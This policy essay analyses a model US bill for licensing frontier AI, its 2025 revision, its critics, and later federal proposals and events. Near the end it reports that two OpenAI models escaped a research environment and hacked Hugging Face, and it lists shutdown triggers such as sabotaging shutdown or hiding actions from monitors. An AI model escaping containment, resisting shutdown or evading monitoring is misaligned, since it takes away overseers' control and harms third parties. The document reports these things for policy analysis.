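Republicans won the presidency and both houses of Congress in November 2024. In April 2025, CAIP replaced the Act with the Responsible AI Act of 2025, which Green-Lowe described as more "Republican-friendly", with more private auditing and less bureaucracy and administrative law.

Under the new version, a developer of a frontier system would have needed an independent auditor to confirm that it had adequate safeguards against catastrophe. A federal office, now called the Frontier AI Administration, would have reviewed the audit and could have demanded further safeguards before granting a permit to deploy. The table compares Mowshowitz's account of the 2024 text with descriptions of the revision by the Center for AI Policy and Green-Lowe.

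| | The Act (2024) | The revision (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who is largely exempt | At first, anyone training a system with less than 10^24 FLOP | Developers who spend less than $1 billion on training, and makers of narrow AI |
| Who assesses safety | Three-member panels that the agency appoints, with help from private evaluators | Independent auditors, whose work the agency reviews |
| Permits | Hardware, training, model weights and deployment | Deployment (CAIP's announcement mentions no others) |
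| Hardware | The agency tracks high-performance chips | Security standards and customer checks for large data centres, and reports from wholesalers who sell 100 or more AI chips in a quarter |
| Emergency powers | Yes | Yes, with compensation for innocent parties |

CAIP also rewrote the liability rules.

The case for compulsory audits starts from a weakness in voluntary ones. Some AI companies already paid outsiders to test their models, but no law required it, so the companies could set the terms. Green-Lowe said most evaluators saw a preview version that lacked some of the final product's abilities, and often had to hurry. If a company needed a satisfactory audit to release a model, the auditor would have some power to insist on more time or fuller access.

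If companies choose and pay their own auditors, a strict auditor may lose the next contract. CAIP's safeguard was the federal office, which would check whether audits were accurate and complete, and could hire technical staff faster and pay them better than the government normally does. The scheme therefore needed less bureaucracy than the Act, but it still needed officials who understood frontier AI well enough to overrule a professional auditor.

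The revision makes some concessions to the critics, but they are smaller than the change of style suggests. An exemption for developers spending under $1 billion would have freed nearly every start-up and university from the law. That threshold is ten times the $100 million in SB 1047, although the California bill counted the cost of a single model. The revision also softened the emergency powers by providing compensation for innocent parties. But it kept the Act's central idea, that a federal office could prevent a company from releasing its product. Will Duffield had called the Act an unconstitutional "system of prior restraint", meaning that people would need the government's approval before they acted, and his objection would also apply to the revision.

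Green-Lowe's stated reason for the new scheme was that it would suit the party in power. Nor did he say that the critics had been right. His reason is consistent with the template defence, since a group that publishes a draft to start a discussion ought to change it for a new audience.

If the 2025 bill was roughly the minimum that would protect humanity, then the first version's separate permits for hardware, training and possession of weights went beyond that minimum, and the revision apparently did not need them. Yet in July 2024 Green-Lowe called it crucial to pass the version that contained them, which is awkward for CAIP. He may have changed his mind about what was necessary, or he may have been describing whatever he thought he could get as necessary.

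Private auditing has since gained supporters in Congress. The FRONTIER Act, a House proposal of July 2026, would require large developers to undergo an annual independent audit and publish a redacted report, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Frontier Act Section by Section* (2026). This suggests CAIP had picked a tool that legislators could accept. There is no evidence that they got the idea from CAIP, and outside audits were a common proposal by then.

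### Readers who wanted the Act to work

The most detailed support for the 2024 text came from Mowshowitz, who called it a "serious, thoughtful model bill". He was glad that CAIP had written a full bill, because people could now debate specific proposals and their drawbacks. His own review did so clause by clause and marked the provisions he thought were "too high too fast", including the 10^24 threshold and civil liability. He thought CAIP had set liability about as high as anyone sane would, though he added that this "is the way of model bills". He expected compromises if anything like the Act came close to passing, and he was not sure that passing it without them would be wise.

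Mowshowitz asked his Twitter followers to read the bill too, but only one, Jules Robins, did. A reference text is of limited use if so few people will read it. Robins said that it would be a "huge win" if Congress took the bill as a starting point, but worried that it was "heavily reliant on top officials very much embracing the spirit of the assignment". Much of the bill would take effect only after further research and rule-making, so an indifferent Administrator could leave those parts unimplemented. Robins acknowledged that the agency might also overreach, and doubted that anyone could design a framework for such an uncertain technology without giving officials powers broad enough to abuse.

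Mowshowitz agreed that the spirit of the rules mattered most, and explained why CAIP could not easily solve the problem through better drafting. If a company can get a permit by meeting a fixed list of technical requirements, its lawyers and engineers will find ways to meet the list without making the model safe. But officials who can look beyond the list and judge the company can also favour their friends. CAIP leaned towards letting officials judge, and included the applicant's reputation as a factor in scoring applications. Mowshowitz was uncomfortable with this because an administration could use it to refuse a permit to someone it disliked, such as Elon Musk.

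The 2024 election gave Robins's worry more force. Had Congress passed the Act that summer, as Green-Lowe asked, President Trump would soon have chosen the Administrator, and his adviser on AI, David Sacks, believed that fear of AI catastrophe was the product of a billionaires' plot. An appointee who shared that view might have approved every application, or refused permits for reasons unrelated to safety. The revision's private auditors would have reduced this dependence on one official but not removed it.

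Another commenter on Mowshowitz's review valued the Act as a source of ideas but thought that enacting it would almost certainly do more harm than good. The commenter roughly counted at least fifty measures in it that no federal law had ever tried. A cook who changes one or two things in a recipe can learn from the result, the commenter wrote, but someone who invents a whole recipe without ever having written one gets a soggy mess and learns nothing about any single ingredient. This is a serious objection to passing the Act swiftly, but a much weaker objection to using it as a reference text, because an office that borrows one section takes on only that section's new measures.

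The revised bill drew a different complaint in May 2025, when a reader on a forum for effective altruists told Green-Lowe that it was "overly prescriptive" and would soon be out of date. Its definition of a frontier model relied in some cases on a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. Over time, the law might cover ordinary models that exceeded the threshold, or miss dangerous ones trained more efficiently. The reader thought Congress should write the law in broad terms and let officials set the numbers.

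Green-Lowe answered that the bill already let them. Section 6 gave the Administrator "full power to promulgate rules", including rules that changed the technical thresholds, and a deputy administrator would have had the job of keeping the standards current. Green-Lowe was right about the thresholds. His reply was weaker on the reader's other point, that the methods of governance might become outdated, because officials who can change a threshold cannot replace a system of audits and permits with something else. Chilson would not have liked the answer, since one of his first complaints about the Act was that it gave an unaccountable agency too much freedom to make its own rules.

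## Which AI systems would have needed a permit

The thresholds that Green-Lowe said officials could change would have determined which developers had to deal with the agency at all. Mowshowitz quotes the definitions of the first three tiers. His summary is the best guide to the permit clauses, and Chilson's article in Reason adds a few phrases from the Act.

### The tiers of concern

Tier 1, "low-concern", was for systems without capabilities likely to pose major security risks. Because nobody can be sure of a system's capabilities before training, the agency would initially treat a system as low-concern if its final training run used less than 10^24 FLOP. Its developer would have no duties. Counting only the final run was lenient because it left out the experiments and failed attempts that come first.

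A system trained with at least 10^24 FLOP went into Tier 2, "medium-concern", unless it qualified for a higher tier. The definition describes systems with "a small chance" of acquiring a dangerous capability, such as one that would speed up work on biological weapons or cyberattacks. Before training, the developer would register a plan with the agency, giving the maximum compute, the system's purpose, the place of training and the final scores on a set of benchmarks (standard tests of what a model can do). Mowshowitz thought it odd to ask for scores before training had started, though the Act presumably meant forecasts. The developer would then test the model every month. If it scored 80% on any benchmark listed in the Act, the developer would have to stop training and report the result, because the system now belonged in Tier 3.

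The Act would have required permits for AI systems in Tier 3, "high-concern", and above. A system was high-concern if it had at least one capability that could pose major security risks, or if its capabilities were "at or very near the frontier of AI development". The drafters included the second test because they believed nobody yet fully understood the threats from such systems. That test would have covered the best models of any year, even harmless ones, and a model could stop meeting it simply because competitors overtook it. The Administrator would also have had to review the high-concern thresholds by 1 September each year and fix any that were inadequate. Mowshowitz argued that the clause should also have the agency drop any threshold it no longer needed.

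The Act left the agency to define "extremely high-concern" systems, but listed what its rules for deploying them should take into account. The agency would ask whether the architecture was fundamentally safe and whether mathematical proofs showed that the system was robustly aligned, meaning that it would reliably act as its developers intended. It would also ask whether the system was inherently unable to help with weapons of mass destruction, copy itself without human help, or speed up science enough to endanger national security. Mowshowitz answered no to every item, with a small reservation about future methods of proof. He concluded that nobody would be allowed to deploy such a system any time soon. He accepted that, but worried that the agency could set the threshold for this category far too high or far too low. This deferred ban is the part of the Act closest to the shutdown that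 MIRI wants, and Chilson's article does not mention it.

### Working out a model's tier

A developer can estimate training compute from two numbers:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to produce the model's prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters. Meta published both numbers for its Llama models, which makes them convenient examples. Llama 2 70B has 70 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens:

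6 × (7 × 10^10) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

That is 16% below the line. Another 400 billion tokens or so would have taken the model over it.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated FLOP | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B (July 2023) | 70 billion | 2 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B (April 2024) | 8 billion | 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10^23 | 1 |
| Llama 3 70B (April 2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10^24 | At least 2 |
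| Llama 3.1 405B (July 2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | At least 2 |

Llama 3 70B is the same size as the Llama 2 model, but Meta trained it on more than seven times as much text. Meta released it nine days after CAIP launched the Act, so the threshold already lagged behind ordinary industry practice the month it was published.

Llama 3.1 405B used about 38 times the compute threshold. The agency could have put it in Tier 3 only if it scored 80% on a listed benchmark, showed evidence of a dangerous capability, or was found to be at or near the frontier. The frontier finding would have been easy to make, because Meta promoted the model as the first open one at the frontier. By 2026 the model was far behind the frontier, so only a benchmark score or a dangerous capability could have kept it in the tier. The Act also exempted existing systems, so Llama 2 would have been exempt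 regardless of its compute.

Other regulators set higher thresholds. According to Fenwick's *The NTIA Report and California AI Bill*, in 2024 the European Union was focusing on models trained with 10^25 operations, while the US federal government and SB 1047 were focusing on 10^26. The EU threshold would have covered only the largest model in the table, and the US threshold would have covered none of them.

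Leading labs have already trained sophisticated models with less compute than earlier ones used, according to *Beyond FLOPs* (2026). The monthly benchmark tests would have partly addressed this, since they could reveal a model that was more capable than its compute suggested. But only Tier 2 developers had to run them, so a very efficient model trained with less than 10^24 FLOP would not have required testing.

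### Applying for a permit

The developer of a high-concern system needed four permits, and each covered something specific. The table follows Mowshowitz's summary.

| Permit | What it covered | What the agency would score |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | One particular collection of equipment | Checks on customers, cybersecurity, protection against physical theft |
| Training | One system, with the features declared in advance | Intended capabilities and why they were safe, a theory predicting how they would develop, a compute limit, safeguards against the model escaping during training |
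| Model weights | Possession of one set of weights | Knowledge of customers' real identities, protection against theft, access only for permit holders, how dangerous the weights were |
| Deployment | The final version of a model, for a specific set of users | Evidence of alignment, traceability, plans to monitor the system and shut it down, the risk of catastrophe |

A company that substantially changed any of these would have had to apply again. Mowshowitz saw the logic but wondered how often ordinary business would trigger a new application. The training permit worried him most, because adding "features" would have required a new one and the Act did not make clear what a feature was. He asked Gemini, Google's AI model, and got the speculative answer that a new button for clearing the chat history might count, but a change that made the model faster or more efficient would not. That answer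 has no legal weight, but a company's lawyers would have faced the same question, and the efficiency change matters more for safety than the button does.

Chilson complained that the agency could halt research if a model proved "too competent". That is roughly right, though the developer would have known about this possibility beforehand. Its training application had to include a plan for notifying the government and responding, up to a complete halt, if the model's abilities differed from the developer's predictions.

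The agency could demand outside audits, penetration tests (attempts to break into the system), watermarks and limits on compute, and it had to explain why it left out any of the listed precautions. It would also score the applicant's incident reporting, its record of forecasting what its models could do, and its "resources, abilities, reputation and willingness" to carry out its plans. Mowshowitz took this last factor to mean that following the rules would not entitle anyone to a permit. He thought it could let an administration punish a company it disliked and could also lock out newcomers. A start-up has little reputation and fewer resources than Google, so it would begin with a lower score even if its model was just as safe. He also disliked the points system because a company might spend a fortune on a model without knowing what would raise its score enough to get a permit. He wanted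 more of the factors to be plain requirements.

Three randomly chosen human judges, called "AI Judges" in the Act, would have decided each application with help from private technical evaluators. They could approve it, refuse it, attach conditions or ask for revisions. They would have had 60 days to decide, although the Act allowed for the possibility that the agency would lack the staff to keep up. A developer who applied for the four permits one after another could have waited 240 days even if every panel met its target. Random selection would have given some protection against favouritism, since nobody could steer an application to a friendly panel, but the Administrator would have appointed all the judges.

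A company that lost could appeal to a fixed board, which could consider the case afresh, and then to the courts. Mowshowitz thought this was backwards. Criminal defendants get several chances because the worst error is to convict an innocent person, but he thought the worst error here was to approve a dangerous model. Jules Robins was happier with the procedure, and liked that disputes tended to end without a permit and that a second official could legally challenge an agency head who was not cautious enough. A commenter on the forum copy of the review, *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, preferred to have technical experts decide, with judges only keeping the process fair.

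The agency would also have kept a register of high-performance AI chips. According to Chilson, anyone who sold, gave away or transported even one such chip would have had to file paperwork, and failing to do so would have been a crime. Mowshowitz wanted the Act to specify which chips it covered. Robins saw a more basic gap, since a regulator looking for large stocks of chips would miss a frontier model trained on scattered machines. Research at Google had suggested that a developer might train one this way, much as the SETI project used volunteers' home computers to search for alien signals. Mowshowitz shared the worry but expected such training to be too inefficient for the most dangerous models for some time.

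### Weather forecasting

Chilson wrote that the agency would govern AI "from weather forecasting to weapons". Green-Lowe replied that the Act "explicitly exempts" weather models.

Mowshowitz's summary fits neither statement very well. It lists weather forecasting among the uses that should qualify for a fast-track form of less than two pages, along with self-driving cars, navigation, recommendation engines, fraud detection, mineral prospecting, economic forecasting, search engines and image generators. Someone who has to file a short form is not exempt. Mowshowitz himself calls these systems "exempt" at one point, so Green-Lowe may just have used the word loosely, but he used it while accusing Chilson of misleading readers about the text.

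Few weather forecasters would have had to fill in even the short form. Google DeepMind trained GraphCast, a leading weather model of 2023, for about four weeks on 32 of Google's specialised chips. If every chip had run at its top speed of 275 trillion operations per second for the whole time, the total would have been about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, a fiftieth of the threshold for leaving Tier 1. Chilson was right that the agency's remit covered weather forecasting, but wrong to suggest that forecasting would be treated anything like weapons. Green-Lowe had said that the first version of the act exempted narrow AI outright. If Mowshowitz summarised the clause correctly, that misdescribed the wording, though Green-Lowe was right about the likely effect. The Center for AI Policy's 2025 revision did exempt narrow AI outright.

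Other critics thought the list was too permissive. Robins feared that a developer could build a very powerful model for a supposedly narrow purpose. Economic forecasting was on the list, for instance, and the best way to predict supply and demand might be to model the future of the whole planet. Mowshowitz had doubts about image generators and thought the fast track should depend on what a system could do, not on what its owner used it for. Search engines soon became an example of this problem. In May 2024, a month after CAIP launched the Act, Google began answering American users' searches with text from its Gemini model, a general-purpose system of the kind the Act was meant to control.

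### Open-source projects

The second dispute is harder to settle. According to Chilson, anyone running an open-source project "must somehow verify and track" who every user was, and check that each one had a "legitimate, pro-social interest", a phrase he put in quotation marks. Green-Lowe said it was false that the Act would force all open-source projects to track their users. In support, he wrote that such projects would pay no application fees and that regulators had to apply the safety rules fairly so as not to put open approaches at a disadvantage. Neither point shows whether a project would have to identify its users.

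Green-Lowe was right about the word "all", because a project in Tier 1 had no duties, one in Tier 2 needed no permit, and the great majority of open-source AI projects in 2024 were far below 10^24 FLOP. Chilson was closer to the truth about projects in Tier 3. The agency would have scored them on whether they knew their customers' real identities, restricted access to permit holders and traced how people used the model. "Must" is too strong for factors in a score, but a project that ignored them would have started at a disadvantage.

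Mowshowitz thinks no such project could pass because of the deployment factors. Users can remove the model's safety training by training it further, so evidence of alignment means little. The developer cannot trace copies, keep them out of countries without adequate AI laws, prevent dangerous modifications, or monitor the model and shut it down. By his count, the project would fail five of the eight factors. It might pass only those about the model's own dangers, such as whether the model could spread by itself or help someone build a biological weapon.

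Mowshowitz found the Act's instruction to weigh the benefits of openness slightly funny. To him, the rest of the clause seemed to be about whether an open-source system might be acceptable if it were not really open source. Chilson's phrase about users with a pro-social interest would fit such a system.

His argument is strong for a model that reached Tier 3 because it could do something dangerous, since an agency that had found such a capability would struggle to justify letting anyone download it. The argument is weaker for a model placed in the tier only because it was near the frontier. Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released with open weights fifteen days after Green-Lowe's letter, would probably have been such a model. Because the Act set no pass mark, the agency could have decided that the benefits outweighed five poor scores, or it could have refused a permit, and Meta could not have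 known in advance which it would do. That uncertainty is a more serious objection than Chilson's complaint about checking users, and Green-Lowe's letter does not address it.

### Was licensing as extreme as critics said?

Americans need government permission to sell a medicine, fly passengers or run a nuclear plant, and *Governing AI R&D* (2025) treats those industries as templates for AI. The comparison also gives some support to Chilson's charge that CAIP's bill would hold back innovation. One commenter under *A New Bill Offer Has Arrived*, who feared extinction and wanted the rules to apply worldwide, said the new agency was meant to stop nearly all dramatic AI innovation, as the commenter believed the drug and nuclear regulators had done in their fields.

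Two senators from opposite parties, Hawley and Blumenthal, had proposed licensing AI, the Act's central mechanism, seven months before CAIP published. Their one-page framework, released in September 2023, called for an independent body to license companies that developed sophisticated general-purpose models such as GPT-4. It would also have covered models for risky uses such as facial recognition, which the Act's tiers were not designed for. The framework did not include the clauses that made CAIP's version easy to attack.

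Their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, covered fewer models, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, but defined developers broadly. Its definition, in the text on congress.wiki, includes anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use. Developers would have had to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment, or pay at least $1 million a day. The bill made release conditional on taking part in the tests and handing over information, whereas the Responsible Advanced AI Act would have required a panel's approval.

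Most laws that passed required less than the model act would have. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the most demanding state bills had failed while modest ones became law. SB 1047 would have put duties on developers, computing providers and auditors. Later laws in California and New York put duties only on developers.

The FRONTIER Act follows the same pattern. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*. A developer that trains a model with more than 10^26 operations must publish a report on its capabilities and risks and tell the government about serious safety incidents, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Annual audits apply only to developers that also have more than $50 million in revenue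 and have spent at least $1 billion on AI development over three years. Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending must retain a licensed verification organisation for continuous assessment. *Congress moves at tech pace* puts that group at roughly five companies.

This bill would license verifiers, but nobody would need a permit to release a model, although the Commerce Secretary could suspend one that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill also lets officials raise its thresholds so that it covers fewer companies over time. By contrast, a commenter on Mowshowitz's review said the Act let the agency make permits harder to get almost at will, but required formal findings before the agency could make them easier to get.

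Anthropic, the leading developer that makes the Claude models, has since asked for more government power than that. On 10 June 2026 it called on Congress to require independent safety testing and to let the government block or delay a deployment that posed a catastrophic risk. Quartz (2026) reported that the plan would cover models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, if the company earned over $500 million from AI or spent over $1 billion on AI research and development. Anthropic (2026) defended publishing specifics in terms similar to CAIP's, writing that it was more confident about some parts than others and that readers would not agree with every proposal. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) noted that OpenAI's rival blueprint would not let the evaluator block a release.

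Under the Act, a model that needed a permit would have stayed off the market if officials had a backlog or did not respond. If the government had only had the power to block models, a company could have released its model unless officials objected in time. The permit requirement gave companies a strong reason to fear an understaffed agency, but it also meant that a dangerous model could not be released merely because the agency was slow.

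The Trump administration had started to hold up releases without a licensing law. An executive order of 2 June 2026 asked companies to submit models for safety testing 30 days before general release. Lobbying had reportedly cut this from 90 days, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). The testing was voluntary, and the order expressly stated that it did not create a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Kahn (2026) reported. The ban covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, DW reported. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, and the department lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman.

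OpenAI then limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and waited until July for approval to release it widely. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that these steps together amount to licensing, because any company that declines a "voluntary" request now knows what happened to Anthropic. The think tank opposes Trump on most issues and so has a reason to put the claim strongly, but the sequence of events supports it. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* likewise says the administration regularly prevents releases based on unspecified criteria.

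These events make the Act's main idea look less extreme than Chilson suggested in 2024. A Republican administration has delayed the release of frontier models, and one of the companies most affected had just asked Congress for a law that would allow such delays. The events give much less support to the rest of the scheme. Neither Anthropic's plan nor the FRONTIER Act requires separate permits for hardware, training and possession of weights, and both start at higher levels of compute than the model Act. The closest match is a proposal from another campaign group, ControlAI, for a three-tier licensing system for frontier developers that would also prohibit certain capabilities, such as autonomous self-improvement.

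The Act would also have given developers published scoring factors, a target date for a decision and a board to hear appeals, all of which Anthropic lacked in June 2026. The Center for American Progress fears that under secret rules a president could give early access to the Republican National Committee and deny it to the Democrats. Mowshowitz had also worried about favouritism under the Act, but applicants could at least have challenged their scores. *What's Worse Than an "FDA for AI"?*, a newsletter article with little sympathy for Anthropic's regulatory strategy, called the export controls "arbitrary" and "unexplained" and predicted that companies would delay new models for fear of more controls.

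## What the government could have done in an AI emergency

Permits would have been no protection in an emergency. Under section 16 of the Act, as Mowshowitz summarises it, the President could have declared an emergency because of an AI-related risk to national security. The government could then have:

- suspended permits
- halted any activity related to frontier AI
- required companies to take safety precautions
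- seized model weights
- limited access to hardware
- imposed a general moratorium
- taken "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the Administrator thought necessary to protect against an imminent major security risk

Suspending a permit would have affected one company, and requiring extra precautions might have cost that company little. A general moratorium would have stopped every frontier developer in the country, however careful. Seizing a model's weights would have taken from a company something that can cost more than $100 million to produce, and left the government holding a powerful model. Mowshowitz mentions no rule in his summary about what officials could then do with it.

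The catch-all at the end of the list covered only imminent risks and actions that fit the purposes of the Act, so the agency could not have used it to close a newspaper, for example. But the Administrator would have decided what was necessary. Mowshowitz took the whole list to mean "full emergency powers related to inhibiting AI". His summary gives no standard of evidence for the President's decision and no minimum level of harm.

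The Administrator could also have acted before the President did, a power Mowshowitz does not mention. Chilson attacked it in Reason, writing that the Administrator could shut down "the entire frontier AI industry" on his own authority. Green-Lowe defended the power, disputing how long a shutdown could last but not that it could happen. Neither man says what the Administrator would have had to find before acting. Chilson describes the harshest measures, such as seizing equipment, as coming after a presidential declaration, so the Administrator probably could not have used every emergency measure alone.

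The bill also contains a drafting mistake about these emergency powers. Section 6, on the agency's rule-making, says that nothing in it limits the emergency powers "granted by Section 11", but in Mowshowitz's summary, section 11 deals with permit appeals. The most likely explanation is that CAIP renumbered the bill and missed a cross-reference. A court would probably have worked out what the clause meant.

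### Two months, six months or a year

Chilson said a shutdown ordered by the Administrator could last six months. Green-Lowe replied that Chilson had inflated the figure, and that without presidential approval the powers would lapse after two months. Mowshowitz reported a limit of one year, which only Congress could extend.

Mowshowitz's figure is compatible with either of the others because he was describing an emergency that the President had declared. Chilson and Green-Lowe contradict each other on how long the Administrator could act without the President.

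Neither Green-Lowe nor Chilson quoted the sentence that sets the limit. Green-Lowe is more likely to be correct, because he had edited the bill and because he named a condition, the President's approval, that Chilson didn't mention. But his claim about weather forecasting in the same letter shows that he didn't always describe the bill accurately. Both numbers would make sense if an order could run for six months in total but would end after two unless the President approved it. Chilson would then have reported the maximum and missed the condition, though this is a guess.

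Even on Green-Lowe's account, the Administrator, a single appointed official, could have closed the country's leading AI companies for two months without any action by the President. He called this "a reasonable precaution for true AI emergencies". He did not say in his letter whether the President could have ended the shutdown sooner, or what the companies could have done if there turned out to be no true emergency.

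The one-year limit on the President was fairly strict by American standards. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, a declared emergency also expires after a year, but the President can renew it alone. Presidents have renewed the emergency that Jimmy Carter declared over Iran in 1979 for more than four decades. CAIP's bill would have required a vote of Congress to extend an emergency, a requirement that Chilson, who called the emergency powers "unchecked", does not mention. The limit would have been much weaker if a President could have declared a new emergency when the old one ran out, and Mowshowitz does not say whether the bill prevented that.

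### Guards, seizures and federal officers

Chilson wrote that after the president declared an emergency, the Administrator could seize and destroy hardware and software, using guards to enforce the order. He quoted the bill as allowing them to act by "physically removing any unauthorized persons from specified facilities" and by "taking full possession and control of specified locations or equipment".

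These quotations are probably accurate, because Green-Lowe had the text and disputed other parts of the article but not these. They also fit Mowshowitz's list. If the government can limit access to hardware, it has to be able to keep people out of the building. Otherwise, staff could walk back into a data centre it had ordered closed and restart the machines.

Other parts of the passage are in Chilson's own words. Mowshowitz mentions seizing model weights but not destroying anything, which is an important difference because the government can return seized equipment if it finds that it made a mistake. Chilson also wrote that officials could "conscript" the FBI and the US Marshals and direct other federal law enforcement officers. "Conscript" makes this sound stranger than it is, since these officers already work for the federal government and enforce its laws. But Chilson's description suggests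 that the head of an AI regulator could have called on the FBI and the Marshals directly, which would have been unusual because both belong to the Justice Department and answer to the Attorney General.

In the same paragraph, Chilson complained that the Administrator could subpoena witnesses, conduct raids and demand evidence for "proactive" investigations. He seems to have been describing the agency's everyday enforcement powers, which would not have required an emergency. Mowshowitz thought the Act's remaining enforcement rules looked standard. Many federal agencies can issue subpoenas, but raids in search of an offence that nobody has yet reported would be harder to defend.

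### Would a president act anyway?

Chilson called the powers "dictatorial" but spent little time explaining why. The main reason to worry is that the officials who declared an emergency would also have gained power from it. They would have acted on a prediction, and if no disaster followed, they could have said that the shutdown prevented it. A President who wanted to hurt a particular company or take its best model would have had a strong incentive to declare an emergency.

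Mowshowitz accepted much of this. He said he hated states of emergency, and he expected that a government allowed to break the law in an emergency would create an emergency in order to do so. But he wanted critics to say what they would prefer if the President concluded that an AI system was about to cause a catastrophe, and whether the President should then ask Congress to pass a law. Mowshowitz thought the President already had the power to stop such a system in practice, whatever the statutes said, and that elections were the check on that power. A commenter on his review imagined the government firing missiles into Google's data centres and arguing about the legality afterwards. Mowshowitz thought it was better to write emergency powers into law than to use them under another name.

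Green-Lowe made a more careful version of the argument in May 2025, when he defended the revised bill's emergency powers. If people lost control of AI gradually, he argued, Congress would have time to pass ordinary laws, and if an AI system improved itself fast enough, no government could respond at all. He wanted emergency powers for the cases in between, where a rogue system or a reckless developer would need a few days or weeks to cause a disaster. Without a plan, he thought, officials might waste that time working out what they were allowed to do, or panic and nationalise the whole industry over a minor threat.

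This is a good argument for having some emergency law, but it supports only part of section 16. A danger that develops over days or weeks justifies letting an official act quickly, and perhaps letting the order stand for two months while others examine the evidence. It does not justify an emergency that lasts a year. The catch-all is also hard to reconcile with Green-Lowe's hope that a law would prevent overreaction, because a clause that permits whatever the Administrator thinks necessary gives a frightened official little guidance.

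Green-Lowe also overstated the gap in existing law when he said the government had no legal authority to intervene. Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024), in *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*, had reviewed the statutes a President might use. They thought a full system for tracking and licensing frontier models would almost certainly need new legislation, but they found several existing laws promising. These included the Defense Production Act, which gives the President powers over industry for national defence, the export control rules, and the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the President block transactions in response to a foreign threat. Congress did not write any of these laws to deal with a malfunctioning American AI system.

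In June 2026, the government used one of these laws, the export controls, against Anthropic. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considered the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear. The episode supports Mowshowitz's prediction that a President would act with whatever law was available. It also gives Green-Lowe an example of a poorly fitting response, because the controls cut off Americans as well.

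Critics of the Act can cite the same episode. The Center for American Progress sees the export controls as punishment and connects them with an earlier dispute over Anthropic's contract for classified work. If that is right, the Act would have given officials who were punishing Anthropic the power to seize its models.

Writing a power into law also makes it harder to challenge. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled against him because neither Congress nor the Constitution had authorised the seizure, and the owners got their mills back. If the government took over an AI company's data centre without a statute, the company could make the same case. Under the Act, it would have had to argue that Congress had no right to grant the power or that the President had misused it. Mowshowitz and Green-Lowe are probably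 right that a President would act in a real emergency, which is a reason to write limits into a statute but a weak reason to include every power an official might want.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, have since proposed a narrower emergency power. Their AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their models and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so.

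Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) linked the U.S. House bill to an incident that OpenAI had disclosed two days earlier. Two of the company's most advanced models had escaped from a closed research environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Lieu cited the hack, along with the White House's recent restrictions on OpenAI and Anthropic. But the hack cannot have been the original reason for the bill, because the text of the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) is date-stamped 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The incident made the bill more urgent and brought it much more attention.

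The bill would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million from AI in the previous year and offer it to others, for example through a hosted service. It would cover only AI systems that took more than $100 million worth of computing power to develop. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update both definitions every year. Systems provided only for personal, academic or non-commercial use would not count.

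The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order only after deciding that a "covered incident" had occurred. An incident qualifies if:

- the AI system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down
- the system does something unintended that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage
- the system conceals an ability, intention or action from the mechanisms for monitoring it or shutting it down
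- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario

Only the second of these requires harm. A system that hid a minor action from its monitoring software could qualify, and AI systems fairly often pursue unintended goals in small ways, so the trigger is broader than the bill's name suggests. The main protection against overuse is that any order must be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of the incident, so the Secretary could start by suspending a single account.

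It is unclear whether the hack of Hugging Face would have qualified, because the bill excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", meaning deliberate attempts to find a system's weaknesses. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* reports that OpenAI said the incident occurred during an internal evaluation that prompted the models to attempt difficult hacks, so OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion applied. The government could have answered that a model is no longer in a test once it has broken into another company, and pointed to the bill's definition of red-teaming, which requires a controlled environment. Lieu and Moran are using the incident to promote the bill, so they would do well to settle this in the text.

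A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights, warn users where it could, and confirm that it had complied, which Homeland Security would then check. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force meanwhile. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The company would also have 60 days to seek review in the federal appeals court in Washington. Ignoring an order could cost the company up to $20 million a day.

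The bill sets no end date for an order. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline for the report and does not require congressional approval. A company could be shut down indefinitely unless the Secretary lifted the order or a court intervened. The bill limits this power less than CAIP's did, which had time limits even on Chilson's reading.

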